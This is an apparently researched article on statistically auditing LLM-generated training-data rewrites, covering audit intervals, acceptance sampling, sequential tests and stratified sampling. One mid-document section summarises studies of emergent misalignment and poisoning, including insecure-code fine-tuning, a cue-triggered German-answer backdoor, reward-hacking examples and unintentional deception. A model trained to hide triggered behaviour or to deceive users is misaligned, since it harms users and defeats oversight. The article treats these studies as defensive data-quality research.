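*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studies models that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. Its experiments required rewrites that changed a paper's presentation but not its claims. A language model wrote the rewrites, a program checked that numbers, equations and citations were unchanged, and a judge model checked the meaning. One of the two authors then audited 99 accepted items without seeing the judge's verdicts. The items included single-paragraph rewrites, complete papers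 with several rewrites, and papers from which the model had deleted one experimental result.

The next table gives the two-sided exact interval for each result. Yang and Wang published their own intervals, and the others are calculated here from the published counts and percentages.

| Audit | What counts as bad | Found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Instruction, input or answer invalid | 92 of 200 | 39% to 53% |
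| *X-Coder* | Wrong solution | 19 of 150 | 7.8% to 19.1% |
| Pan and colleagues | Task only partly matches the intended workflow | 14 of 100 | 7.9% to 22.4% |
| Pan and colleagues | Task can't be completed from the instruction and files | 15 of 100 | 8.6% to 23.5% |
| Yang and Wang | Invalid single-paragraph rewrite | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16.8% |
| Yang and Wang | Invalid paper with several rewrites | 0 of 59 | 0% to 6.1% |
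| Yang and Wang | Invalid deletion of a result | 6 of 20 | 11.9% to 54.3% |
| Du and colleagues | Revised proposal not judged free of further need for correction | 81 of 360 | 18% to 27% |

**Small samples can show that a pool is bad.** Six of the 20 deletions were invalid, and even the lower end of the interval for that rate is almost 12%. All six left the paper incoherent, for example with an empty heading or a count of experiments that no longer matched. Yang and Wang concluded that they couldn't treat the deletions as a clean test of missing evidence. None of the 20 single-paragraph rewrites were invalid. If both kinds had the same rate, all six invalid items would fall among the deletions only about 1% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

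The *Self-Instruct* check was also large enough to support its main finding, that most instructions were useful but the answers were unreliable. About 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct, and an error of several points in either direction would not have changed that finding. The sample was too small to show whether more than half of the examples were valid in every respect, since the estimate was 54%, with an interval from 47% to 61%.

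Picking one example per instruction avoided grouping, but it means the 54% is an estimate for instructions, each counted once. The dataset contained 82,439 examples for its 52,445 instructions, and an example was less likely to be sampled if its instruction had several. The share among all training examples could therefore be different.

**Audits that find no errors need larger samples to show that errors are rare.** The 20 single-paragraph rewrites contained no errors, but the one-sided upper bound is 13.9%. That bound would allow about 460 invalid rewrites in a pool of 3,323 accepted ones. For the papers with several rewrites, the bound is 4.95%. Neither result shows that invalid rewrites are rare, and Yang and Wang don't claim that they are.

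A second judge model also rechecked about a tenth of the items and disputed 30 of the 1,002 that the first had accepted. The author who did the audit judged 13 of those 30 invalid and one uncertain. At least 1.3% of the 1,002 items were therefore invalid, and the share would be higher if both models missed any errors.

The 4.95% bound also applies only to the mixture the 59 papers came from. Two search methods had chosen the combinations of rewrites, and only 19 of the audited papers came from the more systematic one. All 19 were valid, which gives a bound of 14.6% for that method alone. A developer who wants a bound for each part of a pool needs a large enough sample from each part.

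**In the middle of the range, claims go beyond what the samples support.** Pan and colleagues describe their 4,000 tasks as high-quality. If they picked the 100 audited tasks at random, which the paper doesn't state, their audit is consistent with anything from about 350 to 940 of the 4,000 being impossible to complete as written. The attached files also contradicted each other in 5% of cases. Because a task can have more than one problem, the number with at least one problem in workflow, feasibility or consistency could be anywhere from 15 to 34 of the 100. The audit shows that most tasks were usable, but a claim of high quality would need a stricter standard and a larger sample.

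The same audit found 99.8% of the scoring criteria valid, with two wrong. Tasks have about 15 criteria on average, but criteria for the same task come from the same model in the same session and may fail together, so this estimate may be less precise than one based on the same number of independent criteria. At most two of the 100 tasks had a wrong criterion, and the exact interval for two in 100 extends to 7.0%. The task-level figure is more relevant for training because one wrong criterion can distort the reward for a whole task.

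The choice of unit also affects how the human audit in *X-Coder* compares with an earlier test of its verification method. That test used 500 real programming tasks with known answers, and *X-Coder* reported that 7.85% of the selected solutions were wrong. But 7.85% is the average share of tests failed, and 15% of the solutions failed at least one test. A reviewer who marks a whole solution as right or wrong is measuring something closer to the 15% figure, and the audit's 12.7% is consistent with it. The audit's 150 tasks alone leave a range of about 16,000 to 38,000 wrong solutions in a corpus of 200,000.

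The audit revealed more about the cause of wrong test outputs than about their rate. Almost all of them came from one mechanical fault affecting tasks that asked for a function without specifying a standard input and output. About 15% of the dataset was in a style built around such functions, which is 22 or 23 tasks in a sample of 150. If the fault was confined to that style, it must have affected most of those tasks. A sample can therefore expose a common fault even when it is too small to estimate the overall rate precisely. The developers then removed such cases, so the audited rate for test outputs no longer describes the final corpus.

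Du and colleagues had people label all 360 of their revised proposals, so the rate for those proposals has no sampling error. The interval in the table is relevant only to conclusions about other proposals, and it doesn't account for the proposals being grouped into 30 cases.

The result of 81 in 360, or 22.5%, also does not give a bad-acceptance rate, because people labelled all the proposals, not just those with accepted edits. An automatic gate accepted the edits to 291 proposals after checking that the edits were small and replaced text that could be located exactly. It did not check whether they were correct. The other 69 proposals kept their original text, mostly because the gate had rejected the edits. The bad-acceptance rate could be anywhere from 4% to 28%, depending on how many of the 81 were among the 291 accepted. Calculating it requires matching the gate's decision to the human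 label for each proposal, as an appendix to the paper does.

The labels were also less certain than a complete count suggests. Each revised proposal had one reviewer. Reviewers of different revisions also judged the same original proposal, and in 88 of 360 cases the original received one label in the review of its RINI revision and a different label in the review of a direct rewrite based on the same evidence. Reviewers later looked again at the final texts for one proposal per case and judged that 24 of 30 (80%) needed no further correction. A text read by two people counted only if both agreed. The rate is close to the original 77.5%, but with 30 texts the exact interval is 61% to 92%.

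## When should a dataset be passed, and when sent back?

To decide whether to train on the pool, the developer needs a pass rule as well as an estimate. Factories have used such rules since the 1920s, when Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how to judge deliveries of equipment without testing every part. Their method, acceptance sampling, spread during the Second World War, partly because testing a bullet destroys it. An inspector draws a random sample from a delivery, counts the defective parts and accepts the delivery if the count is at most a preset limit, called the acceptance number, c. In an audit of revisions, the dataset passes if the sample contains at most c bad revisions.

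### Two rates and two risks

The developer first chooses two rates. A dataset should nearly always pass at the acceptable rate, pₐ, and nearly always fail at the tolerable rate, pₜ. Either result will do for rates in between.

Because samples vary by chance, an acceptable dataset can fail and a bad one can pass. The developer sets a limit on each risk, α for failing a dataset at the acceptable rate and β for passing one at the tolerable rate. Industry calls these the producer's risk and the consumer's risk, because a wrong rejection hurts the seller and a wrong acceptance hurts the buyer. According to *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans*, from an online textbook, the standard values, based on experience, are 5% for α and 10% for β.

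Those values suit a seller who doesn't want good deliveries rejected. A developer who audits its own data has to do extra work if a good dataset fails, and trains its model on bad examples if a bad one passes. Some developers may therefore prefer a β below 10%, even if α has to rise.

### Finding the smallest plan

A sampling plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c. It must satisfy two inequalities:

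P(at most c bad in n reviews, if the rate is pₐ) ≥ 1 − α,

P(at most c bad in n reviews, if the rate is pₜ) ≤ β.

For a large pool, both probabilities come from the binomial formula. The chance of exactly k bad revisions is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The auditor adds up these chances for k = 0 to c.

No formula gives n and c directly, but *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes a short search that finds them. Starting from c = 0, the auditor finds the smallest sample size that satisfies the second inequality and the largest that satisfies the first. If the smallest is bigger than the largest, no sample size works for that c, and the auditor increases c by one and tries again.

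For an acceptable rate of 1%, a tolerable rate of 3% and risks of 5% and 10%, the search gives these results.

| Acceptance number | Smallest sample that limits wrong passes | Largest sample that limits wrong failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 5 |
| 2 | 176 | 82 |
| 4 | 265 | 198 |
| 6 | 349 | 329 |
| 7 | 390 | 399 |

The search ends at c = 7. The auditor reads 390 revisions, which takes about 32 hours at five minutes each, and passes the dataset if at most seven are bad. Anyone who programs the search can test it on an example from *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, part of the manual for the statistics package Minitab. The example uses the same risks with an acceptable rate of 1.5% and a tolerable rate of 10%, and the answer is 52 reviews and an acceptance number of 2.

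The required sample size depends heavily on the two rates. Lowering the tolerable rate from 3% to 2% raises it from 390 to about 1,235, because 1% and 2% are harder to tell apart than 1% and 3%. Dividing the original rates by ten, to 0.1% and 0.3%, raises it from 390 to about 3,900.

A plan also has some chance of passing datasets at every other rate. The plan's operating characteristic curve plots that chance against the true rate. The next table gives points on the curve for the plan with 390 reviews and for a much smaller plan that allows no bad revisions.

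| True bad-acceptance rate | Chance of passing: 390 reviews, at most 7 bad | Chance of passing: 76 reviews, none bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 99.9% | 68% |
| 1% | 96% | 47% |
| 1.5% | 77% | 32% |
| 2% | 48% | 22% |
| 3% | 10% | 10% |
| 4% | 1% | 4% |

With an ideal curve, every dataset below some rate would pass and every dataset above it would fail. Only an error-free review of the whole dataset achieves that. Larger samples come closer, and the 390-review curve falls much more steeply between 1% and 3% than the other curve.

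### Passing only error-free samples

The 76-review plan is a zero-acceptance plan, sized with the zero-failure formula for a 10% risk of missing a 3% rate. It protects against a dataset with a 3% rate as well as the larger plan does, with a fifth of the reviews, but it fails a dataset with a 1% rate 53% of the time.

Zero-acceptance plans make sense when the filter is very good. If only 0.05% of the accepted revisions are bad, the dataset passes 96% of the time after about six hours of reading. These plans also suit faults so serious that one example is enough to stop, such as usable instructions for making a weapon. A developer would find it hard to defend a written rule that allows seven such examples in a sample, even if the reviewers delete the seven they find.

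For ordinary faults, the small plan can waste more effort than it saves. A dataset will pass 95% of the time only if fewer than 0.07% of its revisions are bad, or about one in 1,500. A developer whose filter normally leaves 1% bad revisions would send back about half of its datasets, although nothing had gone wrong. The developer would also learn little from a failure, since one bad revision in 76 is compatible with any rate from 0.03% to 7.1%. Reviewers who see good datasets fail this often may stop taking failures seriously, or keep drawing new samples until one is clean.

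The choice therefore depends on the rate the filter usually achieves, which a developer can learn from a pilot or earlier audits. ASTM, a standards organisation, similarly advises manufacturers to analyse past inspection results before replacing full inspection with sampling, because sampling saves money only if most deliveries are good enough to pass.

### Double and sequential plans

The plans so far are single plans, in which the auditor reads the whole sample and then decides. If the dataset is very good or very bad, the result is often clear much earlier.

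A double plan uses a second sample only when the first doesn't settle the result. To meet the same limits as the 390-review plan, the auditor first reviews 275 revisions. The dataset passes if at most four are bad and fails if ten or more are. Otherwise the auditor reviews another 275, and the dataset passes if the two samples together contain at most nine bad revisions. At a true rate of 1%, the second sample is needed only about 14% of the time, so the average is about 315 reviews. At 3%, the average is about 440, more than the single plan's 390, unless the auditor stops the second sample as soon as the combined count of bad revisions reaches ten.

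Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on wartime inspection problems, took the idea further with the sequential probability ratio test. After every review, the auditor calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be at the tolerable rate than at the acceptable rate. With rates of 3% and 1%, each bad revision multiplies this ratio by 3, and each good one multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The auditor

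- fails the dataset when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 18;
- passes it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), which is about 0.105;
- reads another revision if the ratio is in between.

The dataset passes after 111 reviews if none of them finds a bad revision. Each bad revision delays a pass by about 55 reviews, and a third one within the first 22 reviews fails the dataset immediately. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 220 reviews at a true rate of 1%, 180 at 3%, and 290 at about 1.8%, the rate at which it takes longest. All three averages are well below 390.

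A single run of a sequential plan can last much longer than the average, especially if the true rate lies between the two chosen rates. Auditors usually set a cap, and Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the sample size of the single plan and applying its acceptance number. The auditor must fix the stopping rule before the first review, because stopping whenever the results look good loses the plan's guarantee. Reviewers also have to judge revisions in random order and record each verdict promptly, which is awkward for a team working in parallel. A sample that ends early gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

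### A test on datasets with known errors

Klie and colleagues compared these plans for human-labelled data under two sets of requirements. The strict set had an acceptable rate of 1%, a tolerable rate of 3% and risks of 1% and 10%. The relaxed set had rates of 2% and 5% and risks of 5% and 20%. As an alternative, they calculated how many reviews it would take to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point (strict) or two (relaxed).

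They then ran each plan 1,000 times on two datasets whose errors other researchers had identified. In CoNLL 2003, a set of sentences with labelled names, 217 of 3,380 sentences (6.4%) had at least one wrong label. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, 499 of 24,799 labels (2.0%) were wrong. The table gives the average number of items read.

| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
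|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double plan | 720 | 314 | 758 | 350 |
| Double plan, second sample cut short | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential plan | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential plan with a cap | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Estimate, assuming the acceptable rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Estimate, assuming the tolerable rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |

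CoNLL's error rate is above both tolerable rates, and nearly every run rejected it. The sequential plans rejected it after fewer than 100 sentences, while the strict single plan needed 585. IMDB was harder to judge because its error rate of 2.0% lies between the two strict rates. The strict runs gave mixed results, and even the capped sequential plan required checking 462 labels on average. Under the relaxed requirements, most methods usually accepted IMDB.

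The paper's main claim is that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer reviews than estimation for the same guarantees. The capped sequential plan supports this, but the single plan doesn't always save work. For IMDB under the relaxed requirements, the single plan took 305 reviews, compared with 260 for whichever of the two estimates needed fewer. The guarantees are also different, because a plan only sorts datasets into two groups and doesn't show roughly how many errors there are, as an estimate does.

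Some of the published numbers are also larger than the stated requirements need. For a large dataset, the search gives a single plan of about 590 reviews under the strict requirements and 226 under the relaxed ones, compared with the published 682 and 305. The published sizes match plans in which the risk of passing a bad dataset is half the stated value. The 620 for the uncapped sequential plan is also odd, since Wald's approximation gives about 110 at an error rate of 2%. The ranking of the methods is probably sound, but a developer should recalculate the sample sizes before using them.

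### What a pass means

An operating characteristic curve gives the probability that a dataset with a given error rate will pass. People often misread it as the probability that a dataset is good if it has passed. Klie and colleagues make a mistake of this kind when they write that an accepted batch has an error rate below pₐ with probability β.

The two probabilities can differ greatly because the second depends on how often the filter produces bad pools, as does the meaning of a clean sample. Suppose a developer uses the 390-review plan to audit pools that contain either 1% or 3% bad revisions. If one pool in ten is at 3%, only about 1% of the pools that pass are at 3%. If nine in ten are at 3%, about 48% of the pools that pass are at 3%, even though the plan and its curve are the same. If every pool were at 3%, one in ten would still pass, and all of those would be bad.

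*Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (2024) uses assumptions about that frequency to design the plan, and lets the producer and consumer each make their own. This answers the question people usually have in mind, but a new filter has no track record to base the assumptions on.

Under the plan's second inequality, a dataset passes exactly when the upper bound on its share of bad revisions, at 90% confidence, is no higher than 3%. At the usual 95%, a passed dataset's bound is 3.3% if seven of the 390 revisions are bad and 1.6% if two are, so the number of bad revisions is worth reporting along with the verdict.

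### Where the tolerable rate comes from

The tolerable rate is an input to the mathematics, so someone has to choose it. Financial auditors choose one whenever they test a company's internal checks, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. Their guidance in the United States is *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. It defines the tolerable rate as the highest rate of departures from the rule that the auditor would accept without relying less on the rule.

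The standard suggests a tolerable departure rate of 5% or less if the auditor plans to rely heavily on the check and has no other evidence that it works, and 10% or more if the auditor relies on it less or has other evidence. With a tolerable rate of 5%, a sample of 60 with no departures is good enough, but one with two or more may not be. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would have no departures only 4.6% of the time, and two or fewer 42% of the time.

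These rates are probably higher than a developer would want, but PCAOB explains why auditors can accept them. A payment without a signature may still be correct, so a 5% rate of departures usually means that fewer than 5% of entries are wrong. A bad revision, however, is itself an error. The tolerable rate for a dataset should likewise depend on how much damage an error does and on what other checks supplement the audit, such as tests of the finished model.

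Experiments can partly measure the damage that bad training examples do. Researchers have trained models on mixtures with different shares of bad examples and tested how the models behave. Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples. The model misbehaved on unrelated questions when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% were insecure code. These results don't establish that a rate of 3% is harmless. At 5%, an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was already noticeably more active, although behavioural tests still detected no misbehaviour. They also warn that their thresholds are not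 lower bounds, because deliberately poisoned data can work at much smaller shares.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports effects from smaller shares of bad medical answers mixed into ordinary instruction data. With 1% bad answers, a score for honesty under pressure fell by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the same models before fine-tuning. On a separate test of deception, the paper puts the threshold for an effect at about 2% bad answers for Qwen and 30% for Llama. The Llama results are too noisy to support a threshold, since the deception rate was 25.7% with no bad answers, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

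The apparent threshold also depends on the questions used to test the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them in the form of a Python string, which resembles the bad examples. Some misalignment remained with only 5% insecure code. A developer who used the standard questions to choose a tolerable rate of insecure code would have set it far too high.

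The share of bad examples may not be the right basis for passing a dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these "poisoned" lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the poisoned share fell from 100% to under 5%, but the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Their explanation is that the model learns from the ordinary lists what is special about the poisoned ones, so it connects German with the name.

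They found a similar pattern with harmful behaviour. Examples of cheating on tasks, paired with a system prompt that asked for it, had little effect alone. When these examples made up 20% of a mixture, misaligned answers under that prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. Both experiments used a cue that appeared in every bad example and in no clean one. Bad revisions that a filter misses may share no such cue, but some could, for instance if the filter fails on one language or type of request.

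Individual examples also differ in their effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the bad examples from a training set can lower the rate of misaligned behaviour by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples are chosen.

These results are hard to reconcile with the theorem by Feng and colleagues, under which a rate of 1% would be harmless. The theorem concerns a two-way classification task, in which correct labels outweigh wrong ones. It doesn't cover bad examples that teach a model a habit it then shows in other contexts.

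The experiments don't establish a single safe rate. Nearly all of them used one deliberately constructed kind of bad example, and they rarely tested shares below 1%, so they can't show that 1% is acceptable or that 3% is too much for an ordinary mixture of clumsy, evasive and harmful revisions. They do justify tolerating a much lower rate of harmful revisions than of clumsy ones. A developer can also test a proposed rate on a small scale by adding known bad revisions to a clean set at that rate, training a model on the result, and testing the model, including on prompts that resemble the bad revisions.

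### Inspecting everything or nothing

The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought acceptance sampling was usually a mistake. His all-or-none rule, from *Out of the Crisis*, is that under certain conditions the cheapest policy is to inspect either every item or none (summarised in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, 2005).

The rule compares k₁, the cost of inspecting one item, with k₂, the cost of letting a bad one through. If a share p of the items is bad, leaving an item uninspected costs p × k₂ on average. It is therefore worth inspecting every item if p is above k₁/k₂, and none if p is below it. If a bad revision in the training data costs as much as 40 reviews, the break-even rate is 1/40, or 2.5%. A developer should then review nothing if the rate of bad revisions is steady at 1%, and everything if it is steady at 3%.

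Sampling doesn't help when each revision has the same known chance of being bad, independently of the others. Finding ten bad revisions in a sample doesn't make the unread ones any more likely to be bad, so an auditor who sends the dataset back because of them is reacting to chance.

The argument is correct under its assumptions, but they rarely hold for revision data. When a filter is new, nobody knows the rate, and a sample is the only practical way to find out. The process may also be unstable, because developers keep changing the prompts, the model that writes the revisions and the filter. Deming's rule assumes that someone monitors the process continuously and keeps out any batch made while it was out of control. Auditing each dataset can do both.

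To see how much instability matters, suppose that half of the pools contain 0.5% bad revisions and half contain 5%, with 100,000 revisions in each and the costs above. The average rate is 2.75%, just above break-even. Reviewing everything takes 100,000 reviews per pool, and reviewing nothing causes average damage equivalent to 110,000 reviews. Because the sample in the 390-review plan usually shows which kind of pool the developer has, nearly all the 0.5% pools pass and nearly all the 5% pools get a full review. The average total of reviews and damage then falls to the equivalent of about 60,000 reviews per pool.

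Deming's formula also assumes that k₂, the damage done by each bad revision, is fixed, so that twice as many bad revisions do twice the damage. But the training experiments suggest that the damage depends on the kind of bad revision and on the data around it. Where full inspection is optimal under the formula, checking a pool of 100,000 revisions at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. Few developers would pay for that, so they need another way to handle a bad dataset.

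The objection is still reasonable for a developer whose filter is stable and whose audits have long given similar results. Further audits of the same size would mostly confirm what the developer already knows, and the time may be better used to improve the filter. Small, regular samples would be enough to notice a change.

### What happens to a dataset that fails

In Dodge and Romig's scheme, inspectors checked every part of a rejected delivery and replaced the defective ones. Doing the same with rejected datasets limits the average rate of bad revisions over a long series, even if the filter gets worse. With the 390-review plan, pools of 100,000 and reviewers who miss nothing, the average rate after inspection can't exceed about 1.1%. It is highest when about 1.5% of the filter's revisions are bad, because three-quarters of the pools then pass without a full review. Worse pools fail more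 often, and the full review then cleans them. ASTM tells users to decide at the start whether they want a limit on this average or protection against each bad delivery.

Full review is realistic only for small datasets, so a developer will often tighten the filter instead. By the odds relation, cutting the share of bad revisions in a pool from 3% to 1% takes an extra check that keeps bad revisions at no more than about a third of the rate at which it keeps good ones. If the check keeps 60% of the good revisions, it can keep at most about 20% of the bad ones. Raising the score threshold achieves this only if bad revisions tend to score lower. If the filter gives high scores to a certain kind of mistake, a higher threshold discards good revisions and leaves those mistakes in. The stricter filter also creates a new pool, which needs its own audit.

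The bad revisions in the sample are the best guide to which remedy will work. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of the departures they find, as well as their number. When a check fails its test, auditors must also reconsider how much other testing they need. A developer can similarly look for a shared cause, as the *X-Coder* reviewers did with the empty test outputs, and test the finished model more thoroughly if doubts about the data remain.

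If most of the bad revisions come from one category, the developer can drop it. In the example pool, dropping the 5,000 high-risk revisions, 300 of which are bad, lowers the rate of bad revisions from 1% to 0.74%. But the model then gets no training on the requests where a good answer matters most. Reading all 5,000 and removing only the bad ones would take about 417 hours, lower the rate to 0.70% and keep 4,700 good examples of how to handle such requests.

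## How should reviews be directed at risky categories?

Few developers can read all 5,000 high-risk revisions, but an auditor can read many more of them than a simple random sample would contain. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the pool into categories, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The strata can be topics, languages, risk levels or groups based on a judge model's flags.

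A classifier usually assigns the categories, because every revision needs one before the sample is drawn. The classifier's mistakes don't bias the estimate for the whole pool, since each revision still belongs to exactly one category. But they do affect the estimates for individual categories, so a low rate in the high-risk category is no evidence about dangerous requests that the classifier labelled ordinary.

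### Combining the samples

Suppose category h contains N_h of the pool's N revisions, and the auditor reads n_h of them and finds that a share p̂_h are bad. The estimate for the whole pool is

p̂ = Σ (N_h/N) × p̂_h,

where Σ means the sum over all categories. Its variance is approximately

Σ (N_h/N)² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h,

where p_h is the true rate in category h. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, use the same formulas to plan tests of AI models, with a small correction for sampling without replacement.

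The auditor can get the same estimate by giving each review a weight. If the auditor reads 200 of the 80,000 ordinary revisions, each revision has a 1 in 400 chance of being selected, so each bad one found counts as 400. The table shows the average result of reading 200 revisions from each category of the example pool.

| Category | Reviews | Bad revisions found | Weight of each | Estimated bad revisions in the pool |
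|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Borderline | 200 | 4 | 75 | 300 |
| High-risk | 200 | 12 | 25 | 300 |
| All | 600 | 17 | – | 1,000 |

The weighted estimate is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%, which is correct. An auditor who forgot the weights would report 17 out of 600, or 2.8%, because a third of the sample came from a category that makes up a twentieth of the pool.

Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each reviewed revision by one over its chance of selection. A bad revision with a 1 in 400 chance of selection gets a weight of 400, so on average it adds one to the estimated total. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any set of categories and any division of the reviews among them, as long as every category gets at least one review.

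But large weights make the estimate less stable. If the 200 ordinary reviews contain no bad revisions instead of one, the estimate falls to 0.6%, and if they contain two, it rises to 1.4%. The problem can be worse when every item has its own selection probability. Liu and colleagues tried an earlier method that does this, selecting test questions according to a cheaper model's uncertainty, and it did no better than uniform random sampling. Questions that the cheaper model was wrongly confident about were unlikely to be selected, and had very large weights if they were. Liu and colleagues switched to broad categories, with every question in a category equally likely to be selected.

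### Dividing 600 reviews

The simplest rule is proportional allocation, in which each category's share of the reviews matches its share of the pool. Equal allocation gives every category the same number. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934, minimises the variance of the overall estimate. It sets

n_h proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

The square root is the standard deviation of the outcomes in the category. A category gets more reviews if it is larger or if its outcomes vary more. For rates below 50%, outcomes vary more as the rate rises.

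In the example pool, the standard deviations are 0.071 for ordinary revisions, 0.14 for borderline ones and 0.237 for high-risk ones. Multiplying them by the category sizes gives roughly 5,640, 2,100 and 1,190. Dividing 600 reviews in proportion to these products, as Neyman's rule requires, gives 379, 141 and 80. The last row of the table is a compromise, with 200 reviews reserved for the high-risk category and the other 400 divided by Neyman's rule.

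| Allocation | Ordinary | Borderline | High-risk | Standard error, whole pool | Standard error, high-risk category | Chance of finding no bad high-risk revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 480 | 90 | 30 | 0.40 points | 4.3 points | 16% |
| Neyman | 379 | 141 | 80 | 0.36 points | 2.7 points | 0.7% |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.43 points | 1.7 points | under 0.001% |
| 200 high-risk, rest by Neyman | 291 | 109 | 200 | 0.40 points | 1.7 points | under 0.001% |

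A simple random sample of 600 has a standard error of 0.41 points, so proportional allocation improves the overall estimate very little. It removes only the variance from differences between the categories' rates, which is less than 2% of the total here. When errors are rare, nearly all the variance comes from differences between good and bad revisions within each category.

The allocations differ much more in what they reveal about the high-risk category. With 30 high-risk reviews, about one audit in six finds no bad revision there, even though 6% of the category is bad. With 200, that almost never happens. In this pool, sampling the risky category heavily has little effect on the overall standard error. Equal allocation increases it by only 0.03 points compared with proportional allocation, and the compromise in the last row doesn't increase it.

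Equal allocation works well here because the large, ordinary category has a low rate of unwanted content and needs relatively few reviews. It would require more reviews if that category were less clean. If all three categories had the same rate, equal allocation would take about twice as many reviews as proportional allocation to reach the same overall precision.

The number of extra reviews that equal allocation requires also rises with the number of categories. Suppose a pool has 12 categories with the same rate, and one of them contains 80% of the revisions. Equal allocation gives that category only a twelfth of the reviews, so the audit needs more than seven times as many reviews as under proportional allocation for the same precision.

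Concentrating reviews very heavily on one category makes the overall estimate less precise, even in the example pool. If the auditor assigned 500 of the 600 reviews to high-risk revisions and 50 to each of the other categories, the overall standard error would be 0.85 points, about twice as large as with proportional allocation.

Review time can also affect the allocation. Morikawa and colleagues note that if a review in category h takes time c_h, the most precise estimate for a fixed total review time comes from sampling each category in proportion to Neyman's number divided by √c_h. Suppose a high-risk revision takes 15 minutes to judge and the others take five. In the 50 hours that 600 five-minute reviews would take, the auditor should read 345 ordinary, 129 borderline and 42 high-risk revisions. The formula cuts the high-risk sample by almost half because those reviews are slow, although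 they may be the most important ones. It optimises only the estimate of the overall rate, so a developer who cares about one category should first set a minimum sample size for it.

### Separate bounds for each category

If each category gets enough reviews, the auditor can also report an upper bound for each. The table gives exact one-sided bounds for the equal allocation, assuming the sample contains the expected number of bad revisions.

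| Category | Bad revisions in 200 | 95% bound for this category alone | Bounds that hold together with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Borderline | 4 | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| High-risk | 12 | 9.5% | 10.6% |

With only 30 high-risk reviews, two of them bad, the bound for that category alone would be almost 20%.

The last column divides the 5% chance of error equally among the three bounds, as in the earlier calculation of 408 clean reviews per category. The developer needs this correction to publish all three bounds, or to name the categories that passed and train only on those. The correction is unnecessary if the dataset passes only when every category passes, because a dataset with a bad category could then pass only if that category passed its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Under that rule, 299 clean reviews per category are enough to support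 a limit of 1%.

Requiring every category to pass makes good datasets fail more often. If each of three acceptable categories independently passes 95% of the time, all three pass only 86% of the time.

A developer who looks at many categories and reports the worst one can also be misled by chance. In the audit of *SynthAVE*, the expert checked 100 labels in each of four languages and overturned between one and five per language, 12 in total. If all the languages had the same error rate, at least one would still have five or more of the 12 errors about 60% of the time. The paper doesn't claim that the error rates really differ, and estimates that detecting a difference would take more than 1,000 labels per language.

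Weighting the bounds in the last column by category size gives a bound of 3.7% for the whole pool. This bound is safe but loose, because the calculation sets all three rates to their limits at once. A simple random sample of 600 with six bad revisions gives a bound of 2.0%. A computer search over the combinations of rates that fit the results can tighten the stratified bound. It is simpler to use a simple random sample for the overall bound and read extra high-risk revisions for the category bound.

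### Weighting by harm

The bad-acceptance rate gives a clumsy answer and a dangerous one equal weight. Financial auditors have a similar problem with large and small payments, and one of their solutions is monetary-unit sampling. Each euro or dollar is a sampling unit, so a €10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be selected as a €100 one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) lists monetary-unit sampling and simple random sampling as the two standard statistical methods for auditing EU-funded spending. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) includes a worked example of how to document monetary-unit sampling.

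The auditor lists the invoices, adds up their recorded values and divides the total by the number of reviews to get a selection interval. With a total of €1 million and 100 reviews, the interval is €10,000. Starting from a random point, the auditor moves through the list €10,000 at a time and selects the invoice that contains the euro at each step. An invoice larger than the interval is always selected, so the EU rules require auditors to examine all such invoices and recalculate the interval for the rest.

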